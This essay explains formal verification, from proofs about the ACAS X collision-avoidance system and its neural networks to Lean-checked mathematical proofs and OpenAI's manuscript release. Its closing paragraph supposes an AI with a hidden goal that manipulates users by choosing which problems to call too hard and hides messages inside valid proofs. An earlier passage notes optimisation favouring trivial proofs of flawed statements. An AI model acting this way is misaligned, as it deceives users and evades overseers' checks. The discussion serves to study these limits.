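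ACAS X chooses instructions using a large table of scores. Engineers describe an encounter by five quantities, such as the difference in height, and divide the range of each into steps. They assign a large negative value to a near collision and a small negative value to issuing an instruction, since pilots will not accept a system that constantly interrupts them. A computer then works backwards in time from states whose outcome is already clear, scoring each possible instruction in an earlier state by averaging over what might happen next. In flight, ACAS X looks up the current encounter, interpolates between nearby entries, and picks the highest-scoring instruction, with some additional rules.

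Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a near collision and 1 point for an instruction. An instruction is then worth issuing only if it reduces the chance of a near collision by more than 1 in 10,000. If it would reduce the chance by 1 in 20,000, the optimal table issues no instruction. So even an optimal table leaves some risk, and its score does not show where that risk lies.

Anyone can read a single entry in the table, but the entries define 29,212,664 separate regions, too many for a person to survey or for Jeannin and colleagues' proof methods to handle directly. The researchers therefore started without the table. For each instruction, they worked out the positions of the other aircraft from which following the instruction would always prevent a near collision.

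For example, suppose two aircraft are flying level, at the same height, straight towards each other. ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is 25 feet per second. The analysis assumes that she accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 feet per second squared. Once she reaches the required rate, her gain in height after t seconds is at least

25t − 25²/(2 × 8.05) ≈ 25t − 39 feet

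She is therefore 100 feet higher after about 5.6 seconds. If she stays level for the full five seconds that the analysis allows before she responds, she needs 10.6 seconds. At a closing speed of 500 knots, the instruction is safe if the aircraft are more than about 1.5 nautical miles apart when she receives it. Climbing faster than the instruction requires would only increase the separation.

The researchers proved the general result with a theorem prover, a program for constructing and checking mathematical proofs. The result uses symbols for speeds, distances and delays instead of particular numbers, so engineers can reuse it when they change the system. The researchers then compared their safe regions with the instructions ACAS X gave and found some conflicts. A conflict means that the proof does not cover an instruction because some flight path the instruction permits could lead to a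 near collision, though a collision may still be unlikely.

The guarantee also assumes that the other aircraft's vertical speed and the horizontal velocity of one aircraft relative to the other stay constant. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the guarantee, since it does not cover an aircraft that turns or starts to climb during the encounter. Littlewood and Strigini noted more generally that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that the description may be wrong.

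### Proving properties of neural networks

Engineers later designed a version for unmanned aircraft, called ACAS Xu, and compressed its table into neural networks to save memory. The networks only approximate the table, so evidence about the table does not automatically apply to them.

In 2017 Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a method for proving properties of neural networks. They used it to prove several properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, including that a network will not report that no action is necessary when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. They also found an input that violated another property.

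Most of these networks' internal units are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With each unit fixed as on or off, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to check. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a practical method must avoid examining most of them.

A tiny network shows how this is possible. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and it computes

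a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. Each of a and b can be as large as 1, so a quick calculation gives an upper bound of 2 for y. This bound is too loose to prove the requirement because it ignores that a and b cannot both be large. Considering positive and negative x separately gives a tighter bound. If x is positive, b is zero and y is at most 1. If x is negative, a is zero and y is again at most 1. These two cases prove the requirement for every possible input, which no number of tests could do.

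Researchers compare tools for this work every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN won by combining a fast way to calculate bounds with repeated splitting. They still describe neural network verification as an open problem. The test problems still include ACAS Xu, nine years after Reluplex, along with some much larger networks, such as VGG-16, an image classifier with well over 100 million parameters.

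Tools still cannot prove everything about a network of that size. A typical question in the competition is whether any small change to one particular image can change how a network labels it. A proof covers only that image and small changes to it, so the next image needs another proof. A tool may succeed with a huge network over a tiny range of inputs and fail with a much smaller one over a wide range, so it is hard to give a single figure for the largest network that anyone can verify.

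Proofs that cover a whole range of inputs are most useful when the inputs are few and the requirement is easy to state, as in collision avoidance. Such proofs are difficult for a large language model, partly because it has so many parameters and partly because nobody can write "gives honest advice" as a condition on the network's numerical inputs and outputs.

A sound proof may not hold for the program that runs, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. The same network can give slightly different answers depending on the software and the order of its calculations. Until 2026, the competition's rules allowed a supposed counterexample to break the conditions by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property while another produced a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Under the new rules, a counterexample's input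 must meet the stated conditions exactly. The organisers admit that results in borderline cases can still depend on the computer.

The tools can be wrong too, and the competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports that a property holds and another reports that it fails, they run the network on the second tool's counterexample to see which is right. They do not need to trust that tool or know how it found the counterexample.

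### Proofs that come with each answer

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Most people would struggle to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. If someone suggests 83 and 97, a short multiplication shows that they are right. The check is the same whether the person used a clever method, guessed, or copied the answer.

In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a form that leaves nothing to the reader's judgement. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the assumptions by fixed rules. An AI system that finds proofs may have billions of parameters that nobody understands, but the kernel never examines them. If the kernel works correctly, it will reject an invalid proof whether the error came from bad luck, poor training or an intention to deceive.

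People therefore have to trust the kernel instead of the system that found the proof. The kernel is small enough for experts to study, and programmers have written independent checkers for the same proofs. This arrangement also works with an unreliable prover. If the prover produces a valid proof only once in a hundred attempts, the other 99 waste computing time but do not lead anyone to accept a false theorem.

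OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model shows the difference between results with and without such proofs. The manuscripts were grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that most of the results took the equivalent of about three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs came with versions in Lean, but OpenAI said that some of the others might contain errors.

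Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after somebody found a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had Lean versions at that point. Mathematicians have to read the arguments for the rest, which can take months or years for major results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says that OpenAI plans to add more Lean versions.

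News reports disagree about whether experts have accepted the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that the group of mathematicians advising OpenAI confirmed them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that the group has not endorsed them. The group advised on how to publish the results, which is different from checking them, so it is safer to treat results without Lean versions as unconfirmed.

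OpenAI said that the model produced nearly every paper in response to a single prompt. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT quoted by Engadget, thought people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. A Lean proof can show that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not whether a person helped, how many attempts failed, or how the model would do on another problem.

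### Does the theorem say what people meant?

The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, and somebody has to make sure that the statement is the right one. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is greater than 2. Suppose that someone formalises this but forgets to require a, b and c to be positive. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A system could produce a perfectly valid disproof in Lean, and it would tell mathematicians nothing about Fermat's claim.

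Some differences are harder to notice. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a statement that uses subtraction can look exactly like the one in a textbook but mean something else. A theorem can also rest on contradictory assumptions, which make it easy to prove but make the proof worthless.

Developers can reward a system whenever a proof checker's kernel accepts its proof. Stronger optimisation cannot make an invalid proof pass a correct kernel, so it does not make this check less reliable, as it does a reward model. Optimisation can still favour a trivial proof of a badly written statement over a difficult proof of the intended one. This is the same problem as a flaw in an objective, but it is confined to the statement, which is much smaller.

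Epoch AI acknowledged this risk when it announced a set of 68 problems for testing AI systems. It said people can trust a solution that passes Lean's checks as long as the problem is stated correctly. Of the 68 statements, 50 came from an existing collection, and an AI system wrote the other 18 under Epoch's direction. Epoch considered those 18 fairly simple and found no errors in its first review, but warned that its staff were not Lean experts.

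The risk may be greater when the same system writes both the statement and the proof. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results found by a version of its Astra model, which also wrote the Lean version of each argument. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no uses of "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of an unproved step. This rules out one kind of gap in the proofs, but mathematicians still have to compare the formal statements, and the definitions they rely on, with the problems the results are said to solve.

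That comparison is usually much less work than checking the whole proof. A theorem may take a few lines to state and hundreds of pages to prove, and once readers have confirmed that the statement is right, they can let the kernel check the proof. This saves less work when the statement depends on long chains of new definitions, because an error in any of them can change what the statement means.

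Programmers can use the same approach outside pure mathematics. For example, a sorting program should return the same items in the right order, and programmers can state this requirement formally and prove that a particular program meets it. An AI system could write both the program and the proof, and its customers would not need to understand the system to trust the result. But the proof would cover only the stated requirements. If they did not limit running time, a program that took a century to sort the list could still pass.

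A proof also gives much less evidence about the system that wrote it than about the answer. A system with a hidden goal could supply valid proofs for years while influencing its users by choosing which problems to solve and which to claim were too hard. It could also hide a message in the wording of a valid proof, as CycleGAN hid a photograph in a map, and the kernel would still accept the proof.
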